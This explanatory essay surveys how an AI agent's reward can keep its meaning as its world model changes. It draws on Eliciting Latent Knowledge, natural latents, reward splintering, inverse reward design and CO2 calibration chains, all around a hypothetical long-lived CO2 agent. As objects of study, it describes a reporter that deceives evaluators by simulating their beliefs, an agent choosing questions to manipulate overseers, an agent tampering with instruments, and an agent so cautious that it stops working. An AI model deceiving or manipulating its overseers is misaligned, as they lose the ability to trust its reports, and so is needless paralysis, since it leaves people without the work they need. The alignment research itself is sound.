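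Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and other machinery. Its predictor, a neural network, takes in camera images and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. Some actions may let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond, while the predicted video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the network has to represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculations.

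The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can see what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator answers from the network's own model of the vault. That model might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The translator computes the human category from the points, just as φ matches new states to old ones. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. The two reporters give the same answers in the simple cases because people are right about those. When the thief's screen goes up, the translator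 answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people mislabel some training cases, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Better training data might separate the two. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the result. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick that a person could think of. AI assistants could teach the observers more, but the network may learn some facts far more easily than people can. The designers could also search for the most accurate model that people could adopt and use. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and the people would also face an ontological crisis.

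Another approach is to penalize complexity. This might favour the translator, which needs only definitions of human concepts, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the definitions become longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like a human's model, while the simulator stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they also describe cases where this fails.

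"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately limits the problem to questions with clear answers. A reporter fails if it says that a stolen diamond is still in the room, but a doubtful verdict on carbon-14 would not count as a failure. The paper argues that clear answers may be enough, because an AI system that keeps people safe gives them time to settle harder questions themselves. That argument is weaker for the CO2 agent, which has to decide in year twenty whether to release the dust and cannot consult anyone until year fifty.

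### Progress on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals, and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

A later mathematical result rules out one kind of solution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that answers questions about the weather. The wind gauge it relies on jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers check its answers against a second station, a capable agent will stop trusting the gauge and estimate the wind from other measurements. But if nobody measures sunshine, the developers can't check answers about sunshine directly and can only reward the ones they believe.

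The paper proves that if the evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluators instead of answering honestly. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, training may still produce a simulator if they would make mistakes in some other situation. This applies to any training method that judges agents only by their behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the obstacle remains even when there is nothing to translate. A method that examines the inside of the network could still avoid the obstacle.

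Experiments suggest that examining a model's internal activity can help. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers trained "quirky" language models to give wrong answers, then used simple classifiers to recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. In these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers. In harder cases, a classifier might find the network's representation of what a person would believe, which is the human simulator again. Other researchers have built tests for detecting tampered measurements.

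*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, with information about how good each one is, and then has the model answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may make honest answers more likely, but Friedl and colleagues' theorem means that it can't guarantee them if the training depends only on the model's answers.

ARC itself has moved to a more basic question, how networks produce their outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports this change of agenda and describes how hard it was to turn ELK into concrete experiments. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director sets out a plan to find step-by-step explanations of networks' outputs, use these to predict their behavior in new situations, and then train better networks. Such an explanation might let developers tell whether a video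 shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because of a screen. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Most of this research concerns a network that has finished learning, whereas the CO2 agent's model would keep changing. Christiano and colleagues note that a direct translator depends on many details of the predictor, so changes in the predictor can easily turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, so it keeps working as long as their format stays the same. The CO2 agent would therefore need a new translator after each major change of model, with no people to label the training cases. In the meantime, a reporter that had learned to simulate its designers would keep giving plausible answers.

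## Tying the reward to categories that different models share

An agent that replaces its world model has to express its old goal in new variables. This would be much easier if any good model had to include certain categories. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* asks why a water bottle seems like a natural concept, while the left half of a water bottle doesn't. If the world makes some categories stand out, designers could define a reward in terms of them and expect it to keep its meaning as the agent's theories and sensors change.

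According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), only a little of the information in most physical systems matters far away from them, and everyday human concepts summarize that information. Under the hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will also learn roughly the same concepts. In the discussion of the paper, Wentworth gives trees as an example. When people looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they went on talking about trees and knew more about them. They didn't conclude that trees had never existed and that forests were full of "cell-trees". The diamond maximizer would likewise need to keep its concept of diamond when it discovers nuclei.

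### Temperature in two halves of a box

Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a sealed box. Every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so what an observer knows about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2025) that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, because it follows from how gases behave.

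Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this intuition into a definition. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers instead of observing directly. Let X₁ stand for the positions and velocities of all the molecules in the left half of the box, X₂ for those in the right half, and Λ for the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).
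- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both. If each half holds 10²⁰ molecules of a simple gas such as helium, their average energy gives the temperature to about one part in ten billion, so the two halves give almost the same value. Once an observer knows the temperature, the path of a molecule on the left doesn't help predict the path of one on the right, except near the middle, where the two may have just collided.

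A natural latent contains everything that the two parts share and nothing else. Some other variables meet only one of the two conditions. "The temperature, plus the speed of one particular molecule on the left" satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the right half carries no information about that molecule's speed. "Whether the gas is hotter than 300 kelvin" satisfies redundancy in nearly every case but not mediation, because the two halves of a gas at 310 kelvin also share that specific temperature.

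Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, but one brother's height is not enough to work out exactly what the two have in common. An exact natural latent exists only when some fixed constraint links the two observations and they are otherwise independent.

### The translation theorem

Two agents, Alice and Bob, can model the same environment in different ways. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a long list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to divide some of what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and that they give the same probability to every combination of the two. It also assumes that each agent's latent variables mediate between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model.

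Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In the "if" half of the proof, X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it consists of information that the two share. In Bob's model, everything they share goes through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain Alice's. In the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

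For a long-lived agent, Alice is the old world model and Bob is whatever model replaces it. De Blanc's method needs both models to look for a match, and the match it finds may be poor. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem lets designers test a category in the first model alone. If the category passes, a translation will exist for every later model that meets the theorem's assumptions. The agent still has to find the translation. If the new model is a neural network, that means searching its internal activity for something that mediates between the same two observations.

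Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin, and prove that

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ mediation error of Bob's latent + 2 × redundancy error of Alice's latent

In their worked example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely at the start. Bob's latent is the coin's bias, and Alice's is whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so the mediation error is zero. The more common side in one batch is almost always the more common side in the other, except when the coin is nearly fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines Alice's latent to within about 0.12 bits. The bound loosens as the number of separate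 observations grows, so sorting 179 CO2 stations into two large groups works better than treating each station as a separate observation.

The theorem tolerates less deviation from its assumption that both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents* acknowledges, in the discussion of its online version, that the theorem can fail when the predictions agree only approximately, although a variant that weights hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does, avoids this. The weakness matters here because the usual reason to adopt a new model is that it predicts something better. However, the two models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If both make the same forecasts of monthly CO2 in two groups of stations, they can disagree about the wind in a particular valley without violating the assumption.

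### Surviving the loss of a detector

Suppose the designers sort the CO2 agent's 400 detectors into two groups of 200, each spread over the whole Earth. Random noise leaves a typical error of about 0.5 ppm in the full network's average and about 0.7 ppm in either group's. If the reward refers to the quantity that can be estimated from either group, the agent could lose half its detectors overnight and still estimate its reward fairly well. Adding new detectors in year twenty wouldn't change the reward. The agent would only have to learn how their readings depend on a quantity it can already estimate from the old ones.

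This reward also offers some protection against badly placed capture plants. Plants built around 36 of 179 stations could lower the plain average, but the other 143 stations would not show the drop. Because the stations don't all share the drop, it isn't part of the latent.

Errors that all the detectors share do belong to the natural latent. If every detector drifts until it reads 10 ppm too low, both groups contain the same bias, so the network's natural latent is also 10 ppm below the true concentration. Sorting the same detectors into different groups won't reveal this. The designers would need a second group of instruments that fail in other ways, such as laboratories that extract CO2 chemically from flasks of air. Wear in the detectors doesn't affect the flasks, so the agent could not recover the detectors' bias from them, and the bias would no longer meet the redundancy condition.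 An offset in the detector software would also fail that condition, unless the agent tampered with the laboratories too.

### Meaning whatever caused the first readings

Philosophers of language face a similar problem in explaining what words refer to. Speakers often know too little about a thing to describe it uniquely, and scientists keep changing their descriptions. This is a problem for the older view that "gold" refers to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind, such as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't rust. The philosopher Hilary Putnam warned that if terms from superseded theories refer to nothing, then no scientific term more than fifty years old ever referred to anything, and today's terms probably don't refer to anything either.

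Around 1970, Putnam and Saul Kripke proposed an alternative, the causal theory of reference. Someone gives a name to a thing or a sample, and other people learn the name and pass it on through the generations. As Scott Soames recounts in *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), Kripke held that this chain fixes what a name refers to, and later extended the view to terms for natural kinds. On this view, "gold" refers to the same kind of stuff as the original samples, even if everything people once believed about it was wrong.

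Designers could define a goal in the same way. They could give the diamond maximizer a stone and define diamond as whatever the stone is made of, leaving the agent to find out what that is. For the CO2 agent, they could define the target as whatever made the detectors' readings vary in the first year. The reward would then depend on the air, and later wear in the detectors would affect only the agent's evidence about it.

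It is hard to decide how much of the history should count. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* points out that a name can change its reference even though nobody can change the original naming. "Madagascar", for instance, once referred to part of the African mainland. The philosopher Michael Devitt explains this by saying that people connect a name to its bearer many times, so later connections can outweigh early ones. If only the first year counts for the CO2 agent, a sensor fault in that year permanently affects its goal. Infrared detectors can also respond to water vapour, for example, so the agent might spend fifty years drying the air. If later years count too, decades of drift or tampering could change what the goal refers to.

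### Which cause?

Burning coal produced some of the CO2 in the atmosphere. Air from around the mast carries CO2 into a tube, where it affects how much light reaches the far end. The light affects the detector's voltage, which produces a reading of 427 ppm. Every step in this chain is a cause of the reading, so an agent with the goal of reducing "the cause of the readings" could pump clean air into the tube, since the CO2 there is one of the causes.

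Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". It also arises for a single sample. Someone who points at an echidna to name it is also pointing at a mammal and an animal, and has to mean it *as* one of these. Likewise, the gas in the tube is CO2, a greenhouse gas and a compound of carbon. A sample of ordinary diamond doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

Paul Christiano has suggested that a very capable agent might believe that distant superintelligences are running many simulations of agents like itself. It could then decide that the most probable cause of its readings is one of their computers, and whoever controlled that computer would have some control over the agent's goal.

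The usual remedy for the qua problem is a hybrid theory, in which a rough description accompanies the sample, such as "the *gas* in the *atmosphere* that makes these readings vary". The reward then depends partly on the agent's ontology again, because the agent has to find gases and atmospheres in each new model. A rough description may still last longer than an exact one, as the concept of a gas survived quantum physics but the idea of a universe made of classical atoms did not.

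Natural latents can help to choose a link in the chain. Each station has its own lamp, tube and surrounding air, so none of these is common to all the readings. Coal burning affects them all, but nobody can work out emissions from the readings alone, since oceans and forests absorb a varying share. The CO2 in the whole atmosphere comes closest to satisfying both mediation and redundancy. These conditions help less in choosing between "CO2" and "carbon in the air" if the two have always risen and fallen together.

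### Goals without a natural category

Many things that people care about may not be natural categories. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that a concept of trees depends mostly on trees, while a concept of justice probably depends on human instincts and therefore on accidents of evolution. A critic of *The Plan* makes the same point about love and humour. Some concepts also change to suit people's purposes. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height, but it changed when aeroplanes made that inconvenient. *The Pointers Problem* observes that people can also value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, which leaves an agent nothing in the world to find.

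Wentworth replies that different minds needn't use the same categories; people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. It is enough that natural categories are separate from one another, with no continuum of slightly different "snows" between them, because pointing roughly at one then identifies it. This would explain how children learn a word from a few examples. An unnatural concept can become natural if enough people act on it, because predicting events then requires it. Wentworth thinks it very likely that the things people's values are *about* are natural categories, but is less sure that the values themselves are.

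This reply is more convincing as a way to learn what people mean today than as a way to preserve a goal. A model that predicts how people use the word "justice" must represent what they call just, including their mistakes, so a reward tied to that representation would change as public opinion changed. The theory also still needs work before it can describe everyday concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* expects that cars and trees will need structures that combine several latents, and *The Plan* acknowledges that the mathematics gives little guidance on how a model will represent the information.

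The CO2 agent has an easier target, since the concentration of a gas is about as natural as its temperature. But the theorem applies to a fixed pattern of observations, and the agent can change the pattern. Before it releases any dust, all the CO2 in the air is free, so one latent covers both free CO2 and total CO2. Afterwards some of the CO2 is bound to the dust, and the two quantities vary separately. Measurements from infrared detectors that filter out dust would share information about the free gas, while measurements from laboratories that heat the dust to release its CO2 would share information about the total. Both quantities would then be natural latents, and a better model of the atmosphere would include them without indicating which one the governments had wanted to reduce.

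## Treating the reward as evidence and growing cautious when its meaning splits

Once the CO2 agent can release dust, its written reward could mean either free CO2 or total CO2. The agent could pick one by a fixed rule, as a utility rebinding scheme would, or it could treat the written reward as evidence about what the governments wanted. They wrote "minus the CO2 in the atmosphere" in a world without the dust, where both meanings would have led the agent to the same actions. The wording is therefore good evidence about their wishes in that world, but no evidence about which meaning they would choose now. On this view, the agent should work out which meanings fit the evidence and take care where they call for different actions, rather than extend its reward automatically.

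Reward splintering is one case of what Armstrong calls model splintering, in which concepts break down when a world model changes. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept over into the new model. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this, but Armstrong explained on AXRP that temperature had two. One led to the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the other led to the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study.

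### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong describes a model as a set of three things, M = {F, E, Q}:

- F is the set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- E is the set of environments where the model is supposed to hold.
- Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others, as the gas laws do.

A new model M* is a refinement of M if it covers all of M's environments and is better in some way, such as being more accurate. A map *q* takes environments in the new model back to the old one by leaving out the added detail. If the new model distinguishes between gases, *q* turns "a litre of nitrogen" back into "a litre of gas". A refactoring of the old reward R is a reward R* in the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

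R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment *e* with an old counterpart

In Armstrong's example, every object is either a smooth red cube that stays dark at night or a furry blue egg that glows. The reward is the number of red objects. The agent refines its model by adding shape and glow. It could now count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, and each count is a refactoring of the old reward. Any weighted mix whose weights add to 1 is also a refactoring, even "cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red", which penalizes redness. These all give the same total as long as the features occur together, so the reward has not splintered.

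Suppose one furry red cube then turns up among a billion ordinary ones. Counting red objects gives 1,000,000,001, counting smooth ones gives 1,000,000,000, and the old reward doesn't favour either method. The difference is only one in a billion, but the agent can make it much larger. Armstrong's example also contains a trillion eggs, which an agent that counts red objects could paint red and one that counts smooth objects could shave.

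The definition must also exclude rules like "Count the red objects except for this one." That rule matches the old reward on all the old cases, and if such rules were allowed, any change in the world would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which are simple to express in the new features and stay close to the old reward. Naturalness is a matter of degree. A reward splinters when two natural refactorings of it give different rewards.

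Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this point. Evidence that a person has always wanted more money in the bank doesn't rule out that they will want less once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that predictions about the physical world face the same problem, and that human preferences don't usually reverse for no reason. Programmers could write that assumption into the method by hand. This seems reasonable, but the method then relies on the programmers' judgment about which changes matter.

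### Comparing with the first model

A reward can also splinter without any single step looking suspicious. Suppose an agent that sees only colour learns to count red objects in a place where all red objects are cubes. It then moves to a place with red eggs, where it naturally keeps counting red objects, and later becomes able to see shapes. Counting red objects is still the obvious choice if the agent compares its new model with the previous one, but "red objects" and "cubes" fit equally well if it compares the new model with the one it had in training.

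The CO2 agent could make the same mistake. In year fifteen it releases some dust while its model still has a single variable for CO2, which it estimates from infrared detectors that filter out the dust. That variable now tracks only the free gas. In year twenty the agent adds a second variable for bound CO2. Going by its most recent model, it would keep the reward on the free gas, although the first-year model is equally consistent with rewarding the total. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to check each new model directly against a model of its training environment. However, a map between models twenty years apart is probably harder to find than one between neighbouring models.

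The two steps in this example are also different types of change. In a discussion with Armstrong, Holtman separated cases where an agent meets something new from cases where it changes its own model. In the first case, for example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat even if its features never change. Holtman made this distinction because the two cases need different preventive measures. Designers can control or monitor the agent's surroundings in the first and restrict how it learns in the second.

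### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned the idea of reward as evidence into an algorithm. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, and she forgets that the robot might meet some. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it.

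The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. For a possible true reward *w*,

P(written reward given *w*) ∝ exp(β × value under *w* of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each possible true reward, given the written one. On a map without lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice's written reward is therefore equally good evidence for both, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

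The same reasoning applies to sensors. In another test, the robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the new map, lava read as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot relied on neither alone and went to a target that both sensors recognized. A CO2 agent with two kinds of instrument could likewise refuse to chase the lower reading when they diverge. But if both instruments drift in the same direction, the agent has no disagreement to detect.

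The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. It did about as well in a harder version with no lava feature, where Alice's reward was a linear function of 50 raw measurements. It did worse when software first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward used those labels. The robot had to find a reward on the raw measurements that matched behaviour based on the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. A robot that took Alice's reward literally did worse too, because the software was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. Detectors that report everything they detect as "ppm of CO2" could hide something new from the CO2 agent in the same way.

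### How cautious to be

An agent that has identified several possible meanings of its reward still has to choose a plan. Suppose the CO2 agent assigns equal probability to its reward meaning free CO2 or total CO2. It can spend its budget on capture plants, which would lower both by 10 ppm, or on dust, which would lower free CO2 by 30 ppm but leave the total unchanged.

| Plan | Fall in free CO2 | Fall in total CO2 | Average | Worst case | Product |
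|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture plants only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Dust only | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| ¾ capture plants, ¼ dust | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

An agent that maximizes the average would spend everything on dust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this amounts to acting on a single averaged reward, so the agent's uncertainty no longer affects its choice. Their robot instead samples possible true rewards and picks the plan with the best worst case, which here means capture plants. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as taking actions whose reward varies little across the possibilities.

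The robot can find the worst case for a whole route or for each step separately. The step-by-step method is more cautious, because a different reward can be the worst one at each step. It also worked much better in the tests. The researchers suggest this is because a sampled reward then has to give the worst value for only one type of terrain, not for all types at once.

A worst-case rule also depends on the reference plan against which the agent measures the others. In the table, that plan is doing nothing. If it is the dust plan instead, dust scores 0 under both meanings, while capture plants score −20 for free CO2 and +10 for total CO2. Their worst case is then −20, so the agent chooses dust. In general, a worst-case agent keeps its reference plan unless another plan is better under every meaning.

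Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the robot's typical behaviour in training, an uncertain robot tries to behave as it did in training. The training reference worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the training map.

Armstrong would reserve this kind of caution for when the reward has splintered. One way to measure splintering is to average the best possible scores under each meaning, then subtract the best possible average score. In the table, the best scores are 30 and 10, which average 20, and the best average score is 15, so the gap is 5. Without dust, the gap would be zero and the agent would have no reason to be cautious.

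He also suggests a milder rule of adding the logarithms of the scores, which ranks plans the same way as multiplying the scores. Under this rule, the best plan in this example spends a quarter of the budget on dust. The rule suits goals that can share resources, but it fails when one possible meaning is the exact opposite of another. On AXRP, Armstrong called such mixing a placeholder for a better method.

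### Finding the possible meanings

None of these rules helps if the right meaning is missing from the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless its set of possible rewards includes a good approximation of the true one. Armstrong considers finding good candidates one of the bigger challenges, and his company, Aligned AI, has tried to automate the search.

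*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early test in CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They did this less often if some of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent that used their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After training on the usual levels, it explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no information about reward there. ACE then produced two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The researchers compared four agents on 50,000 new levels:

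| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that maximizes the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chooses the right reward | 71.70% |

The person's choice between two pictures supplied only one bit of information, but it made a clear difference. Even without that bit, the averaging agent did better than the standard one, because it pursued the coin as well as the right-hand end. The last agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper has no comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from poor play.

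*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of ACE to images and text. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos stands on snow. A classifier could learn to recognize either huskies or snow, because both fit the labels. ACE trains several classifiers that all fit the labels, then shows them new photos without labels. It finds the photos on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. One classifier may end up recognizing huskies and another snow.

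ACE requires an assumed minimum for how often the two concepts disagree in the new data. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six datasets in which the concepts disagreed in 10% to 100% of cases. With an assumed minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it was best at rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. The right setting for the CO2 agent could change as the agent released more dust, though the paper also describes ways to estimate the rate without labels.

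Related methods are also sensitive to the choice of learning algorithm. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that using the second-best one could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more candidates didn't solve the problem.

These methods also need examples in which the concepts no longer coincide. Armstrong describes a picture with one handwritten zero above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could identify the picture from any curve in either zero. The program learns which distinctions are useful from pictures that combine the parts in new ways. The CO2 agent would have to simulate such cases in its world model, because real ones would occur only after it released the dust.

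### Asking people

If the agent can't settle on a meaning, it could ask the governments, which Armstrong called a practical stopgap for current systems. But people may misunderstand what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered in front of the ball, but people watching on video thought it had succeeded and approved. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the people believed. If an agent accounts for their belief that they saw a grasp, it can conclude that they value grasping, not hovering.

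In their model, a person cares about a list of features, each with a value to that person. The person's ontology gives the true strength of every feature in any course of events, but the person may misjudge those strengths. The person's score for something they observe is therefore

score = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (the value of that feature)

In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories. The first contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, each with a strength of 1, and she gives it −3. Her scores give four equations with four unknowns, and solving them shows that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. The agent can then use any other story's real features to predict how much she would like it.

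The scores don't always identify the right reward. If a person reviews four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them, the scores contain no information about how much the person minds such flaws, and a reward that favours them fits the scores as well as one that penalises them. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even if they never find the other flaw. The governments could similarly score some imagined cases with dust before they leave.

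Lang and Forré prove that the agent can use its own features instead of the person's, as long as a linear translation turns both its features and its model of the person's beliefs into the person's own, and the scores leave no ambiguity. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model and prompting that model to think like a typical human evaluator. They haven't tested this, and they call matching the person's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. They also assume that the person's features have a definite strength in every possible future. If the governments' concept of atmospheric CO2 leaves open whether bound CO2 counts, the agent has no correct strength to recover.

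The agent also has to know whom to ask, and its concept of "the programmers" can become ambiguous like any other. After thirty years, the original team may have retired, a new agency may hold the contract, and an AI system may answer the agency's messages. Each of these could be a natural successor to "the programmers". Armstrong would reply that the agent should extrapolate the concept of deference too, starting from examples of well-intentioned human assistants. The agent could also act only on answers that all the plausible successors agree on. But it would then need to have partly solved concept extrapolation before it could ask for help with the rest.

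Having the right people available would not resolve Armstrong's worry that an agent might pick its questions to get the answers it wants. He suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expects this to fail eventually too, once the agent can predict and steer how people would label new examples. The agent would then have to rely on its own judgment, perhaps with some extra caution.

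### Fifty years of caution

Holtman doubts that caution can be a complete solution, because no measure of uncertainty will detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of the process. That describes the aim fairly, but small gaps in detection matter more over a long period. If a check catches 95% of dangerous changes and the agent faces twenty of them, the chance of catching all twenty is about 36%, assuming the failures are independent. External audits could catch some of the changes the check misses, but the CO2 agent has no such audits.

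An agent can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. They expect the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. If the agent has no one to ask, each new possible meaning can only lower a plan's worst-case score or leave it unchanged. As the agent's model becomes more detailed, fewer plans may beat the reference plan under every meaning. If the reference plan is to do nothing, the agent could eventually stop working. At the recent rate of 2.6 ppm a year, fifty years of inaction would allow CO2 to rise by 130 ppm.

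Learning more can also reconcile the possible meanings. Armstrong imagines an agent that has separate rewards for making people happy and for enforcing the law, and doesn't know what to do when they conflict. It might later learn that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to settle the conflict. The CO2 agent might likewise learn from old records that the governments wanted to limit warming. It could then measure how much heat bound CO2 traps to decide whether that CO2 counts. But a reward based on warming could also favour shading the Earth from the sun, which raises the new question of whether the governments wanted that.

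A better reference plan would reduce the harm from any remaining uncertainty. If the plan is the agent's behaviour in the first year, the agent will keep building ordinary capture plants whenever it is unsure about something new. This works only while building them remains possible and safe, and the governments would have to choose the plan before they leave.

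## Keeping a reference standard outside the agent's control

Even an agent that has worked out what its reward means still depends on its instruments, and comparing them with one another won't reveal a drift they all share. The last of the five proposals therefore relies on a reference standard, on the view that a measured reward keeps tracking what it was meant to track only if something outside the agent's control fixes its scale.

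In the simplest case, someone feeds a detector gas from two cylinders of known concentration. The replacement detectors of year twenty read 403 ppm when the true value is 400, and respond 5% too strongly. Given gas at 350 ppm, they read 350.5. The two readings are 52.5 ppm apart when they should be 50 apart, so the correction is

true value = 400 + (reading − 403) / 1.05

A single cylinder would have shown the 3 ppm error but not the 5% one. This calculation does not use the old detectors, so their wear does not affect the new ones.

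### The chain behind a CO2 reading

Someone first has to find out what is in the cylinders. JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, calls a result traceable if it relates to a reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds some uncertainty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has a single such chain for atmospheric CO2. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, maintains it for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

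At the top of the chain are 19 aluminium cylinders of natural air, the primary standards, with concentrations from about 250 to 800 ppm. Every two or three years, the staff measure them with a manometer, an apparatus that works out amounts of gas from pressure. Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021), in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration*, describe the procedure. The staff fill a six-litre glass vessel with air from a cylinder and record its pressure and temperature. They then pump the air through traps at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where the CO2 freezes. After removing any water, they let the CO2 evaporate into a vessel of about seven millilitres and record the pressure and temperature again. The amount of gas in a vessel is proportional to pressure × volume / temperature, so

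CO2 fraction ≈ (P × V / T for the CO2 in the small vessel) / (P × V / T for the air in the large vessel)

The full calculation also allows for small departures from this law and subtracts nitrous oxide, which freezes along with the CO2. For air at 400 ppm, the CO2 ends up at about a third of the air's original pressure, which is easy to measure. The method uses the ratio of the two volumes, plus thermometers and a pressure gauge that outside laboratories have calibrated, so it doesn't need any other CO2 standard.

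Every measurement uses up some gas, so the laboratory uses the primaries only to assign values to secondary cylinders. It uses the secondaries to assign values to a third set, which it sends to monitoring programmes around the world. The programmes use this set to calibrate the working standards for their instruments' day-to-day measurements. With the laboratory's current laser instruments, passing the scale on adds an uncertainty of only about 0.01 ppm.

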